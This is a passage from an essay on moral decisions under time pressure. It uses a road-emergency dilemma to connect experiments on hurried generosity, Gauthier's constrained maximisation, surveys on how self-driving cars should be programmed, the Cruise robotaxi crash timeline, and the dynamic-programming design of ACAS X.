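| Condition | Revealed the bystander's payoffs | Took the €8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden payoffs, no limit | 58% | 66% |
| Hidden payoffs, 8 seconds | 26% | 87% |
| Visible payoffs, no limit | – | 53% |
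| Visible payoffs, 5 seconds | – | 59% |

The deadline made no significant difference when the harm was in plain view. When students had to click to see the harm, far fewer looked under the deadline than without it, and more than nine in ten of those who didn't look took the €8. Most of the increase in self-serving choices came from students not looking. Among students who did look, the hurried ones also took the €8 more often than the unhurried ones, 69% to 48%, but this comparison included so few students that the difference may be due to chance.

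Taking the €8 gives the chooser €3 more and the bystander €3 less, so anyone who values a stranger's euro slightly less than her own will take it. The choice therefore doesn't prove narrow rationality, even in students who had seen both payoffs. The experiment is better evidence of whether students attended to the bystander than of how much weight they gave him.

Jarke-Neuert and Lohse expected students to use the deadline as an excuse, telling themselves they had no time to look. To test this, they ran a follow-up in which the bystander's payoffs were visible and the students' own were hidden. Students need no excuse for not checking their own earnings, yet those in a hurry skipped that information too. Jarke-Neuert and Lohse conclude that people in a hurry avoid information because it might reveal a conflict they would then have to resolve.

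This result makes it harder to judge a driver who swerves without checking the shoulder. She may care only about herself and so have no reason to look, or she may be hurrying to avoid a hard decision. The pedestrian is in the same danger either way. But if Jarke-Neuert and Lohse are right, a driver who was avoiding the decision might well have braked if the pedestrian had been in plain view.

### People who risked their lives

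The players in these games had a few dollars at stake, while Hare was thinking of people with much more to lose. Researchers can't ethically put people in mortal danger, so Rand and Epstein (2014), in *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, studied people who had already faced it. The Carnegie Hero Fund gives medals to civilians in the United States and Canada who voluntarily risk their lives to an extraordinary degree to save someone they aren't responsible for. Rand and Epstein searched the news for interviews with people who received the medal between 1998 and 2012, and found 51 who described how they decided to act.

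Online participants rated the heroes' statements from 1, for a fast and intuitive decision, to 7, for a slow and reasoned one. They also rated ordinary people's statements about times when intuition or careful reasoning had served them well. The heroes' statements averaged 2.61, compared with 2.84 for the statements about intuition and 6.23 for those about careful reasoning. Christine Marty, a 21-year-old student who rescued a 69-year-old trapped in a car by a flash flood, said "I'm thankful I was able to act and not think about it."

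Rand and Epstein tested whether the heroes acted on impulse only because they had no time to deliberate. They asked other participants to read a description of each rescue and estimate how long the hero had to act before it was too late. In 36 of the 51 cases (71%), the typical estimate was at least a minute. Heroes who had more time did not describe their decisions as more deliberate.

These interviews are good evidence that someone can risk her life for a stranger without first reasoning her way past the instinct of self-preservation. They can't show that acting on impulse makes people more likely to help, because everyone interviewed had received a Carnegie Fund medal for helping. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who each see a stranger in danger, 900 react at once and 5% of them attempt a rescue, while the other 100 think first and 10% of them do. That makes 45 impulsive rescuers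 and 10 reflective ones. More than four in five rescuers would say that they acted without thinking, even though the people who thought first were twice as likely to attempt a rescue. To find out whether impulse makes people more or less likely to help, a researcher would also need to interview people who didn't help.

The interviews also exclude rescuers who died. The survivors will include too few people who acted without thinking if that is deadlier than hesitating, and too many if it is less deadly. The survivors were also speaking to journalists after the event, when "I didn't think" may sound more modest than a description of weighing one's life against a stranger's. Memories of a few frightening seconds are unreliable too. Kermit Kubitz, who was stabbed while defending a girl from a man with a knife, attributed his action to instinct, but he also recalled thinking that the man could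 kill him.

The heroes' situation also differs from the driver's. They accepted danger to help somebody already in it, whereas a driver who swerves moves her own danger onto somebody who was safe. A person might be brave in one situation and not in the other.

### From what people do to what they should do

Experiments of this kind cannot show how much weight the driver should give the pedestrian. If researchers found that 90% of drivers swerve, the pedestrian's risk would still be 30%. At most, the finding would help to excuse the driver. Likewise, even if people's first impulses were generous, that would not prove that generosity is right.

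First impulses can be mistaken, so an option isn't better just because people choose it more often in a hurry. To check that their deadlines made people rely on intuition, Tinghög and colleagues used a task in which people imagined winning €5 by drawing a coloured jellybean. They could draw from a bowl of 100 beans, 9% of them coloured, or from a bowl of 10, with 10% coloured. A third of the hurried people chose the large bowl, which contains more coloured beans but offers a lower chance of winning, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had to wait.

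Experiments can, however, undermine a factual premise in a moral argument. The argument from time depends on the premise that people can't consider others before the deadline. But Tinghög's participants gave their money away in 44% of choices when they had only 7 seconds to decide. With 5 seconds and the payoffs in view, 41% of Jarke-Neuert and Lohse's students gave up €3 so that a stranger would have as much as they did. The driver has less time, but she doesn't have to read a table of payoffs.

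The results can also help people choose better rules in advance. If haste mainly stops people from looking, urging drivers to care more about pedestrians will do little good. It would be more useful to train drivers to keep track of who is on the shoulder, so that they already have that information in an emergency, or to give them a rule about what to assume when they don't.

Yudkowsky's case for fixed prohibitions also depends on the claim that danger biases people's judgment in their own favor. Experiments with games played for small sums have found no consistent bias towards oneself or others, but they test this claim poorly, because a player who stands to lose four dollars has little reason to deceive herself.

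## Which rule would a self-interested person choose before the emergency?

A driver who chooses a rule before she sets out, as Mill recommends, could still choose a selfish one and always swerve. But before the emergency, she doesn't know that she will be the one in the car. She also walks beside roads, and when she does, her safety depends on another driver's rule. Even if she cares only about her own survival, she has to consider which rule she wants other people to follow.

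### Four averages

Suppose that whenever people get into an encounter like the road case, they are equally likely to be the occupant or the pedestrian. The impartial rule is to brake, and the narrow rule is to swerve. A person's risk as an occupant depends on her own rule, and her risk as a pedestrian depends on other people's. Her average risk is halfway between the two:

| Her rule | Everyone else's rule | Risk as occupant | Risk as pedestrian | Average |
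|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | Impartial | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Narrow | Narrow | 2% | 30% | 16% |
| Narrow | Impartial | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Impartial | Narrow | 10% | 30% | 20% |

If she could choose one rule for everybody, she would compare the first two rows and pick the impartial rule, even if she didn't care about strangers, because it lowers her own risk from 16% to 6%. But if she chooses only for herself, other people's rules stay as they are, and swerving lowers her risk by 4 percentage points whatever they do, from 6% to 2% if they brake and from 20% to 16% if they swerve. Everyone else can reason the same way, and if they all do, each person's risk is 16%.

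Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If neither confesses, both get token sentences for possessing firearms. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do.

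A game has this structure if each player ranks defecting alone best, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and cooperating alone worst. On the road, the corresponding risks are 2%, 6%, 16% and 20%. The public goods game is a version with more players.

The encyclopedia also describes the dilemma as a trade that fails. Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, while Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one. Each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, though both would gain from swapping. Drivers who brake for each other make a similar trade. Each gives up 4 points of safety by braking and gains 14 points because the others brake.

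### People who are nearly always in the car

The trade is worse for someone who seldom walks. If she is the occupant in a fraction p of her encounters, her average risk is 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p when everyone is impartial, and 2p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 28p when everyone is narrow. The two risks are equal when p = 7/9.

| Share of encounters as occupant | Everyone impartial | Everyone narrow |
|---|---|---|
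| 0% | 2% | 30% |
| 25% | 4% | 23% |
| 50% | 6% | 16% |
| 75% | 8% | 9% |
| 7/9 (about 78%) | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 4.8% |

Anyone who is the occupant in more than 7/9 of her encounters does better if everybody swerves. She faces no dilemma, because the narrow rule is best for her both as a private choice and as a common rule.

A person whose chance of being the occupant is exactly 7/9 is a pedestrian twice for every seven times she is an occupant. That ratio, 2/7, is also the threshold for the welfare weight. When a selfish person chooses a common rule, she in effect weights the pedestrian's welfare by the ratio of the times she expects to walk to the times she expects to ride. If she expects to do both equally often, the weight is 1 and she chooses as an impartial person would, and if she expects never to walk, the weight is 0.

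A majority vote would not necessarily protect pedestrians either. Every encounter has one occupant and one pedestrian, so if some people are usually occupants, others must usually be pedestrians. Suppose everyone has the same number of encounters, and 62.5% of people are occupants in 80% of theirs, while the rest never ride. If everyone switched from the impartial rule to the narrow one, the riders' average risk of death per encounter would fall from 8.4% to 7.6%, while the walkers' would rise from 2% to 30%. A self-interested majority would vote for the change, although it would raise expected deaths per encounter from 0.12 to 0.32.

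### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

People who agree on the impartial rule are still tempted to break it. David Hume illustrated the problem with a story, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each needs the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens second doesn't expect the other to return the help once the first harvest is in, so neither helps and both lose their crops.

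In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that a rational person would keep such agreements voluntarily. His argument compares two kinds of people (MacIntosh, *Two Gauthiers?*, 1989). A straightforward maximiser does what is best for herself in each choice. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she recognises as constrained maximisers, even when she could gain by cheating them, and does what is best for herself when dealing with anyone else.

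Suppose people could read each other's dispositions perfectly. A constrained driver would brake for a pedestrian who would brake for her if they changed places, and swerve if he wouldn't. Two constrained people would each face an average risk of 6%. A straightforward maximiser would face 16% with everybody, because nobody would brake for her. She therefore has a selfish reason to sincerely become a constrained maximiser, because other people would detect a pretence.

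According to *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021), Gauthier also thinks a constrained maximiser should cooperate only where the result is nearly fair and nearly the best available, because someone who accepts any improvement on universal non-cooperation will often lose out. Replacing the narrow rule with the impartial one lowers the risk from 9% to 8% for someone who is the occupant in 75% of encounters, and from 23% to 4% for someone who is the occupant in 25%. These two people could agree that the impartial rule helps them both and still argue over whether the more frequent occupant deserves something in return.

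### How well must people recognise each other?

Nobody can read strangers perfectly, so Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance. To see how much better the judgments need to be on the road, suppose that half the population is constrained, and that each constrained person judges strangers correctly 70% of the time and brakes whenever she judges the other person to be constrained.

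1. Two people who never brake for each other each face a risk of 16%. Always braking for others would add 4 points to a person's risk, and having others always brake for her would subtract 14.
2. A constrained person brakes for 70% of the constrained half and, by mistake, for 30% of the narrow half. That is half of everyone, which adds 2 points.
3. Other constrained people recognise her 70% of the time, so 35% of everyone she meets would brake for her. This subtracts 4.9 points and leaves her at 13.1%.
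4. A narrow person never brakes. The constrained half mistake her for one of themselves 30% of the time, so 15% of people would brake for her. This subtracts 2.1 points and leaves her at 13.9%.

Being constrained is slightly better here, and stays better as long as people judge correctly more than 64% of the time. The threshold is 83% if only 10% of the population is constrained, and 58% if everyone else is. But if people are only guessing, a narrow person always does better than a constrained one.

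A driver with a second to look at a stranger on the shoulder can only guess whether the stranger is sincere. Gauthier argued that constraint can seem irrational to people who have neglected their ability to detect sincerity, but that the neglect is irrational, not the constraint. This is a fair reply for business partners, who can learn each other's reputations, but no amount of practice would help a driver at motorway speed.

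In a slower encounter, even a modest chance of being found out can support cooperation. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, model a player who thinks that if he switches to defecting, the other player may notice, perhaps by sensing his guilt. They show that this belief can account for much of the cooperation in experiments. Suppose two people have agreed to brake for each other, and one considers switching to the narrow rule. Her risk is 6% if she keeps the agreement, 2% if she switches unnoticed, and 16% if the other person notices and switches too. She should therefore keep the agreement if the chance of being noticed is above 2/7.

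Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The road calculation has this weakness because it treats the share of constrained people as fixed while one newcomer decides whether to be constrained. If everyone chooses at once, nobody can assume that share in advance. If nobody is constrained, a newcomer gains nothing by being the first.

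Constrained maximisation also protects only people who can reciprocate. A child who is too young to drive cannot brake for anyone in return, so a constrained driver has no selfish reason to brake for her unless someone else, such as her parents, would respond to how the driver treats her. An impartial driver would brake whether or not anyone might reciprocate.

### Why comply when the moment comes?

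Suppose a driver has become a constrained maximiser, and other people recognise this and follow the impartial rule around her. Then the lorry sheds its load in front of her. She has already benefited from the others' cooperation, and swerving is still safer for her. If nobody will find out, it is hard to see what selfish reason she still has to brake.

Gauthier answers that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to adopt. MacIntosh objects that, by the same reasoning that led a person to adopt the disposition, she should now drop it, because she already has the benefit she adopted it for. Only an irrevocable disposition would prevent this. She could have a selfish reason to want one, just as someone might want to be hypnotised into keeping promises. But MacIntosh says that if the disposition forces her to brake against her own preferences, she has only arranged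 to behave irrationally.

His solution is for her to change her preferences. If she comes to want strongly enough to cooperate with other cooperators for its own sake, braking for such a person will maximise her expected utility in the emergency. In the road case, she would have to raise the welfare weight above 2/7 for anyone who would do the same for her. She would then no longer be narrow, although her reason for changing was.

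MacIntosh accepts that some people may be psychologically unable to acquire such a preference, and they would need the irrevocable mechanism. His proposal also doesn't help a driver who never changed her preferences and is asking, with the load already on the road, whether she has a selfish reason to brake. Gauthier himself had given up constrained maximisation by 2013.

The objection matters less for a machine. A car's software can apply a fixed rule without being tempted to drop it, and its braking doesn't have to be a free and rational act. The philosopher Peter Danielson therefore asks how to design players for the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his players are computer programs that can read and run one another. One approximates Gauthier's constrained maximiser, cooperating with copies of itself and defecting against programs that always defect.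 But if one program is designed to copy its opponent's move and the other to do the opposite, they can keep checking each other forever without reaching a decision.

A pedestrian has no program for the car to read, so the car can't base its decision to brake on his disposition. Its maker can still commit it to braking for everyone and publish that rule. The temptation to defect then arises earlier, when a customer chooses a car.

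### What people approve of and what they would buy

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of people in the United States, each with between 182 and 451 participants. They asked what self-driving cars should do when they can save pedestrians only by killing their own passengers, and compared "utilitarian" cars, which minimise the number of deaths, with cars that always protect their passengers.

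In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Asked to rate the most moral way to program a car from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimise deaths), they gave a median answer of 85. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one. As in the tunnel problem, that isn't evidence of selfishness, since an impartial person would be indifferent between the two deaths.

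People's answers changed when the researchers asked what they would buy. In the third survey, 259 people rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. When they imagined riding with a family member, the median was 50 for the protective car and 19 for the utilitarian one, although on average they still rated the sacrifice as moral. Anyone who chooses a car that would kill 20 pedestrians to save herself and a relative gives each pedestrian less than a tenth of the weight she gives herself or her relative.

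In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several kinds of car. They gave the car that kills its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points when judging its morality, 50 when judging whether they would like other people to have it, and 33 when judging whether they would buy it themselves. This is the pattern of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person wants others to cooperate but prefers to defect.

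A self-interested person in that position ought to welcome a law that imposes the impartial rule on everyone, since it would lower her own risk from 16% to 6%, but the participants mostly didn't. In the fifth survey, of 376 people, average support for legal enforcement was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and his colleagues warn that regulation could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

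Participants may have rejected a rule that would have made them safer because they distrusted government or expected to ride much more often than they walked. The buying questions also asked them to imagine themselves inside the car. Someone who pictures only the occupant's side sees that the impartial rule raises her risk in the car from 2% to 10%, but overlooks that it lowers her risk on foot from 30% to 2%.

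*Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) interprets the third survey more optimistically. It points out that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the utilitarian car, and that most cars carry only one person. If so, the conflict may be weaker on most journeys than the answers about relatives suggest. But this depends on one survey, and participants in the sixth survey still tended to oppose regulation when they imagined riding alone.

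All the participants were paid 25 cents to answer hypothetical questions about cars they couldn't yet buy, and the researchers acknowledge that such attitudes may change. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) reports a related experiment in which people drove through dilemmas in virtual reality. The drivers generally spared as many of the human-like figures as they could, which agrees with what the surveys found about people's moral judgments. The result is weak evidence about which cars people would buy, because a driver who chooses to hit the smaller of two groups may have nothing of her own to lose.

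### Is programming a car one choice or many?

An engineer who programs a car has time to reflect, which a driver lacks. Thoma points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the engineer must also make the choice explicit, and that this choice determines how a large number of cars will act.

LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) contrasts two ways of looking at such a decision. From the individual perspective, the question is what a single car should do, given how the other cars already behave. From the aggregate perspective, the question is which set of driving styles would be safest for everybody. In the prisoner's dilemma, taking the individual perspective means comparing 6% with 2%, or 20% with 16%, which favors swerving. Taking the aggregate perspective means comparing 6% with 16%, which favors braking.

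A large carmaker can't take the individual perspective even if it cares only about its customers. Suppose its customers are pedestrians in half of their encounters, and it makes a share s of the cars they meet. If it switches all its cars from braking to swerving, its customers' average risk falls by 4 points from the encounters in which they are riding, but rises by 14s points from those in which they are walking and meet one of the company's cars. If s is more than 2/7, the switch increases their overall risk. Each customer would still be safer in a car that swerved while the rest braked, so the company may be tempted to sell one anyway.

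In *Getting machines to do your dirty work* (2023), Francis and Karhu reject the idea that a car should be programmed to do whatever a good human driver would do in the same situation. They call this idea the Reduction to Acts Thesis and define it as the claim that programmers may make a machine perform a certain kind of act in a situation if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to perform it there. They argue that the thesis is false because a programmer gives the machine a disposition, which it may act on many times or never.

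One of their arguments is that other people can know about a disposition in advance and respond to it. They imagine police robots programmed to attack immediately whenever hostages are taken, killing both kidnappers and hostages. If everyone knew this, there might never be another kidnapping, so it may be permissible to program the robots this way, even though it would be wrong for an officer to order such an attack on real hostages. A car's rule could also affect how people behave. Pedestrians who know that cars always brake might take more risks near roads, and an engineer has to consider that when choosing the rule.

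Their other argument depends on not knowing who will benefit. Three unconscious patients have a disease that will develop into one of three equally likely forms. Each form would spare a different patient and kill the other two. A drug would save those two but kill the patient who would have lived. Most people would think it wrong for a doctor to give the drug once she knows whom it will kill. But if she has to program a medical robot before the disease develops, programming it to give the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3.

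To show that the program is permissible, Francis and Karhu first suppose that the form of the disease is unknown and divide the drug into three drugs that each affect only one patient. Giving one patient his drug halves his risk and does nothing to the others, so it is permissible, like a dangerous operation on someone who would probably die without it. The same is true for the other two patients. Giving all three drugs has the same effect as giving the original, so giving the original must also be permissible, and so must programming the robot to give it later.

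The road case doesn't test the thesis, because an impartial driver and an impartial programmer would both choose braking. Suppose instead that braking leaves the occupant with a 30% risk and the pedestrian with a 2% risk, while swerving leaves the occupant with 2% and the pedestrian with 10%. Many people would say that a driver may not turn her car towards someone who was nearly safe. But people who expected to be the occupant half the time and the pedestrian the other half would all prefer a rule to swerve, because it lowers their average risk from 16% to 6%.

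This justification is weaker than the one for the medical robot, where all three patients have the same chances. People know roughly how often they ride and walk. Someone who is the pedestrian in more than 7/9 of his encounters would be in greater danger under the swerving rule, so choosing it would not be in his interest.

A rule can be objectionable even if it is in everyone's interest beforehand. Francis and Karhu describe a community that fits its ambulances with automatic brakes, which won't stop for a pedestrian if stopping would kill a greater number of patients on board. Many people would find this wrong even if it improved everyone's chances of survival. Francis and Karhu claim only that being in everyone's interest beforehand gives a rule some justification, not that it always makes the rule permissible.

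The philosopher Johann Frick proposes a stricter test, under which a procedure is permissible only if every step, including any that a machine carries out, is justifiable to each person when it happens. The pedestrian could then object when the car turns towards him, whatever his chances were a year earlier. Francis and Karhu reply that a machine isn't a moral agent, so its turning isn't the kind of thing that can be justified or unjustified. People have to justify their own actions, such as programming the car and putting it on the road.

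Their view raises the problem of compliance again. If an engineer could override the car as it turned, it might be right to program the swerve and then right to prevent it. Francis and Karhu suggest limiting their claim to systems that nobody can override. Alternatively, the fairness of the original procedure might give people a reason to abide by its result, as it does after a fair lottery.

### Whose attitude to risk?

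The moral proxy problem, as Thoma calls it, is the question of whom a machine acts for. The machine could act for what she calls a low-level agent, such as a car's owner, or for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator who controls many cars. In a prisoner's dilemma, the two may agree, because each owner can see that a common rule would make her safer, but Thoma argues that they can still disagree about risk.

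In one of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car is approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of crashing with another car and killing two people. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.002 against 0.003. Thoma thinks that many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

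But a designer might have to settle 100,000 such cases at once. Staying in lane would then lead to about 300 deaths and changing lanes to about 200, with only a 0.7% chance of more than 250. To the designer, caution in each case looks unreasonable, since it would almost certainly lead to more deaths overall. Unlike the drivers in the prisoner's dilemma, a cautious owner gains nothing from a common rule, because the odds in her own encounter are the same whatever other cars do.

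Thoma sees a drawback in either answer. If cars follow their owners' attitudes to risk, more people will almost certainly die. If cars follow their designers' attitudes, owners are bound by decisions they wouldn't have made, and companies or governments take control of choices that individuals used to make. Some philosophers would let owners adjust their cars' ethical settings because they think a compulsory setting would be paternalistic. Thoma replies that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately hers.

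In the road case, braking is the more cautious choice and also leads to fewer expected deaths. If the two people's risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them dies is 11.8% with braking and 31.4% with swerving, and the chance that both die is 0.2% with braking and 0.6% with swerving. An owner who sets her car to swerve would therefore have to defend giving the pedestrian's life less than 2/7 of the weight she gives her own, because a personal attitude to risk can't justify the setting.

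## How does a machine choose in seconds or less?

A carmaker can choose a rule months before any crash, but the car still has to recognise in a fraction of a second that the rule applies. In the road case, a computer can compare the two acts almost instantly once it has the four risks, but working out those risks takes longer.

### Where the time goes

Between an event on the road and the car's response, a typical self-driving system goes through five steps:

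1. Sensing: cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, take readings many times a second.
2. Perception: software groups the readings into objects, labels them and tracks them from one moment to the next.
3. Prediction: the software estimates where each object is going.
4. Planning: it compares the paths the car could take and picks one.
5. Actuation: it sends commands to the brakes and steering, which need a moment to take effect.

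The delays add up, and a mistake in one step carries over into the next. A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is a well-documented example. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, and one of its front wheels ran over her. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from an investigation that Cruise commissioned:

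| Seconds before the taxi hit her | Event | Taxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane | 17.6 mph |
| 2.0 | The taxi's software loses track of her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently | – |
| 0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| 0.41 | The software predicts a collision | – |
| 0.25 | It sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
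| 0 | The taxi hits her | 18.6 mph |

The command to brake came 0.53 seconds after she entered the lane. At 18.4 mph a car covers 27 feet a second. It needs about 14 feet to stop if its brakes can slow it at 0.8 g, a reasonable figure for a dry road. That left about 7 feet, or a little over a quarter of a second, for everything that had to happen before braking. According to Koopman, the taxi would have missed her if it had started to brake when she entered its lane.

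This delay happened because the software failed to anticipate the danger. It wasn't weighing her life against somebody else's, since the taxi had no passengers. Nearly five seconds before the impact, the software was already predicting paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for the possibility that the two would collide. Earlier, while she was crossing the taxi's lane, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

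### Ways to meet a deadline

An anytime algorithm has a usable answer from the start and improves it until interrupted. The computer scientists Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in the 1980s. A car's planner might start with "brake in lane" and then examine other paths, keeping whichever is safest so far. At the deadline, the car follows the safest path it has found. Similarly, the medical program Protos refined its estimates until more refinement wasn't worth the delay.

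The order of the calculations matters if the planner may have to stop early. In the road case, one planner could estimate the occupant's risk for both acts and then the pedestrian's. If the deadline came halfway through, it would have only the occupant's risks, 10% for braking and 2% for swerving, and the car would swerve, as it would if it had been designed to ignore the pedestrian. Another planner could estimate both people's risks for braking and then for swerving. Halfway through, it would have a total of 0.12 expected deaths for braking and nothing to compare it with, so the car would brake. Both planners give the pedestrian full weight if they finish, so an engineer who wants an impartial result under a deadline has to choose the right order of calculations as well as the right weights.

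Engineers can also compare all the options beforehand and store the best act for each situation. The machine then only has to look up the right entry, as Mill's sailors do with their almanac.

Another option is to let a complex planner run and add a simple safety monitor that can override it. The monitor checks something easy to measure, such as whether the road ahead is clear, and triggers a fallback action if the check fails. Cruise's taxi had such a check. By the time the taxi braked, its software no longer reliably classified the object ahead as a pedestrian, but it detected something in the road and treated it as a possible person. Koopman counts this among the things that went right.

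A monitor can also rule out actions. Robohub's *Ethical robots* describes a robot that tests each possible next action in an internal simulation and blocks the unsafe ones, leaving its ordinary controller to choose among the rest. Some designs combine approaches. *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, by Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone, starts with a collision-avoidance rule for drones, which engineers already trust within a certain range of settings. A policy computed in advance then adjusts the settings for each encounter so that the rule isn't needlessly cautious.

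### How ACAS X works

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its predecessor, TCAS, uses many hand-written rules. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and assumes that the pilot will respond after five seconds. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one pilot followed TCAS and the other obeyed an air traffic controller who had contradicted it. Reversing the advice to the first pilot would have prevented the collision, but the rules didn't allow TCAS to do that.

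Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Its designers treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model with four parts:

- The states are the possible positions and velocities of the aircraft. An adequate model may need 10 million of them.
- The actions are the instructions the system can give the pilot, including none.
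- For each state and action, the model gives the probability of each state that could come next.
- A near midair collision has a large cost and an alert has a small one. Reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb or descent also costs something.

A computer uses dynamic programming to find the action that minimizes the expected total penalty in every state. It starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet and works backwards.

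A miniature version with invented numbers shows the method. Suppose that heights come in levels, that being at the same level when the aircraft meet costs 1,000, and that each alert costs 10. Without an alert, our aircraft has an 80% chance of staying at its level and a 10% chance each of drifting up or down by one. If the pilot is told to climb, it has an 80% chance of rising one level, a 10% chance of rising two and a 10% chance of staying where it is. Descending works the same way in the other direction. These are the expected costs of staying silent and of telling the pilot to climb:

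| Levels above the other aircraft | One step before meeting: no alert | One step before: climb | Two steps before: no alert | Two steps before: climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 110 | 90 | 29 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 19 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The computer first fills in the columns for one step before the meeting. At the same level, climbing carries a penalty of 10 for the alert plus a 10% chance of the 1,000 penalty, for an expected total of 110. The computer then uses the lowest total in each row to fill in the columns for two steps before the meeting. Climbing from the same level again carries a penalty of 10 for the alert. It also has an 80% chance of leading to a position with a penalty of 10, a 10% chance of one with a penalty of 110, and a 10% chance of one with no penalty, so the expected total is 29.

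Because each column uses the results of the one after it, the computer never has to follow a whole flight path. The real problem has more possible paths than there are particles in the universe, but a desktop computer computes the table in about ten minutes. The table takes up about 300 MB.

In flight, the system takes new measurements every second, works out the probabilities of the states the aircraft might be in, and looks up what to do. Suppose that in the miniature, one step before meeting, our aircraft is equally likely to be at the same level as the other aircraft or one level above it. Averaging the two rows gives a penalty of 450 for no alert, 60 for climbing, and 460 for descending, which might take our aircraft down into the other one. The pilot should climb because that has the lowest average penalty.

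Designers can also build waiting into the table. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height and there is still time, it can be better to wait and see which ends up higher, since an early instruction might have to be reversed.

The pilot is the slowest part of the system. Kochenderfer and colleagues show a simplified table that assumes pilots take exactly five seconds to respond. It contains no alerts in the last five seconds because they would come too late. The real system allows for a wide range of delays, since pilots may not all respond alike. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that assuming one fixed response in the calculation can make the system less safe when pilots respond differently.

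In simulations, ACAS X cut the risk of a near midair collision to 4.8% of the risk with no system, compared with 9.0% for TCAS, and it gave fewer alerts overall. But it gave 10,363 alerts to aircraft using closely spaced parallel runways, where TCAS gave 7,580. This happened because ACAS X relies on a table computed in advance from a model, and its designers hadn't modelled that procedure. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) point out in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that earlier safety analyses severely restricted what the other aircraft could do, so the guarantees from those analyses are limited too.

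### Two crews, one cost

Two aircraft that each make a sensible choice can still collide if both climb. To prevent this, when a large aircraft's system issues an alert, it sends the other aircraft a message ruling out either a climb or a descent. If the two systems choose incompatible manoeuvres at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number has to reverse. The number has nothing to do with who is on board, so the rule is rather like drawing lots, which is how Hecaton would have decided who got the plank, except that the numbers are assigned beforehand.

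The designers considered both crews when they set the penalty for a collision. In the miniature, the 1,000 could stand for 500 for each crew. A designer who cared about only one crew would enter 500 instead, but the computer would do just as many calculations and the table would be just as large. The same is true of a table for the road case. The car could look up the result equally fast whatever welfare weight the designer had used, so Mill's answer to the argument from time works for a machine like this too.

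With ACAS X, each crew protects the other by protecting itself, because a collision is bad for both. Replacing 1,000 with 500 therefore wouldn't change any of the best acts in the miniature. In an emergency dilemma, protecting one party conflicts with protecting the other, and the weight given to their interests can change which act is best. So ACAS X doesn't show that people's interests are easy to reconcile.

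Taking a pedestrian into account also requires a larger table if the entries depend on where he is. With ten possible positions, the table would need ten times as many entries, and the car's sensors would have to locate him in time.

### The robot that saved neither

A machine that protects others can also waste time if it has no way to settle a near-tie. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that internally simulated its possible actions to predict their effects on itself and others. Its task was to keep other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. When one headed for the hole, the robot would sometimes risk its own safety to prevent the fall, so its procedure wasn't narrow.

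The researchers then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once. In some runs the robot saved one or the other, but *New Scientist* reported at the time that in 14 of 33 runs it wavered for so long that both fell in. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) includes one such run and describes the robot's behaviour as "dithering".

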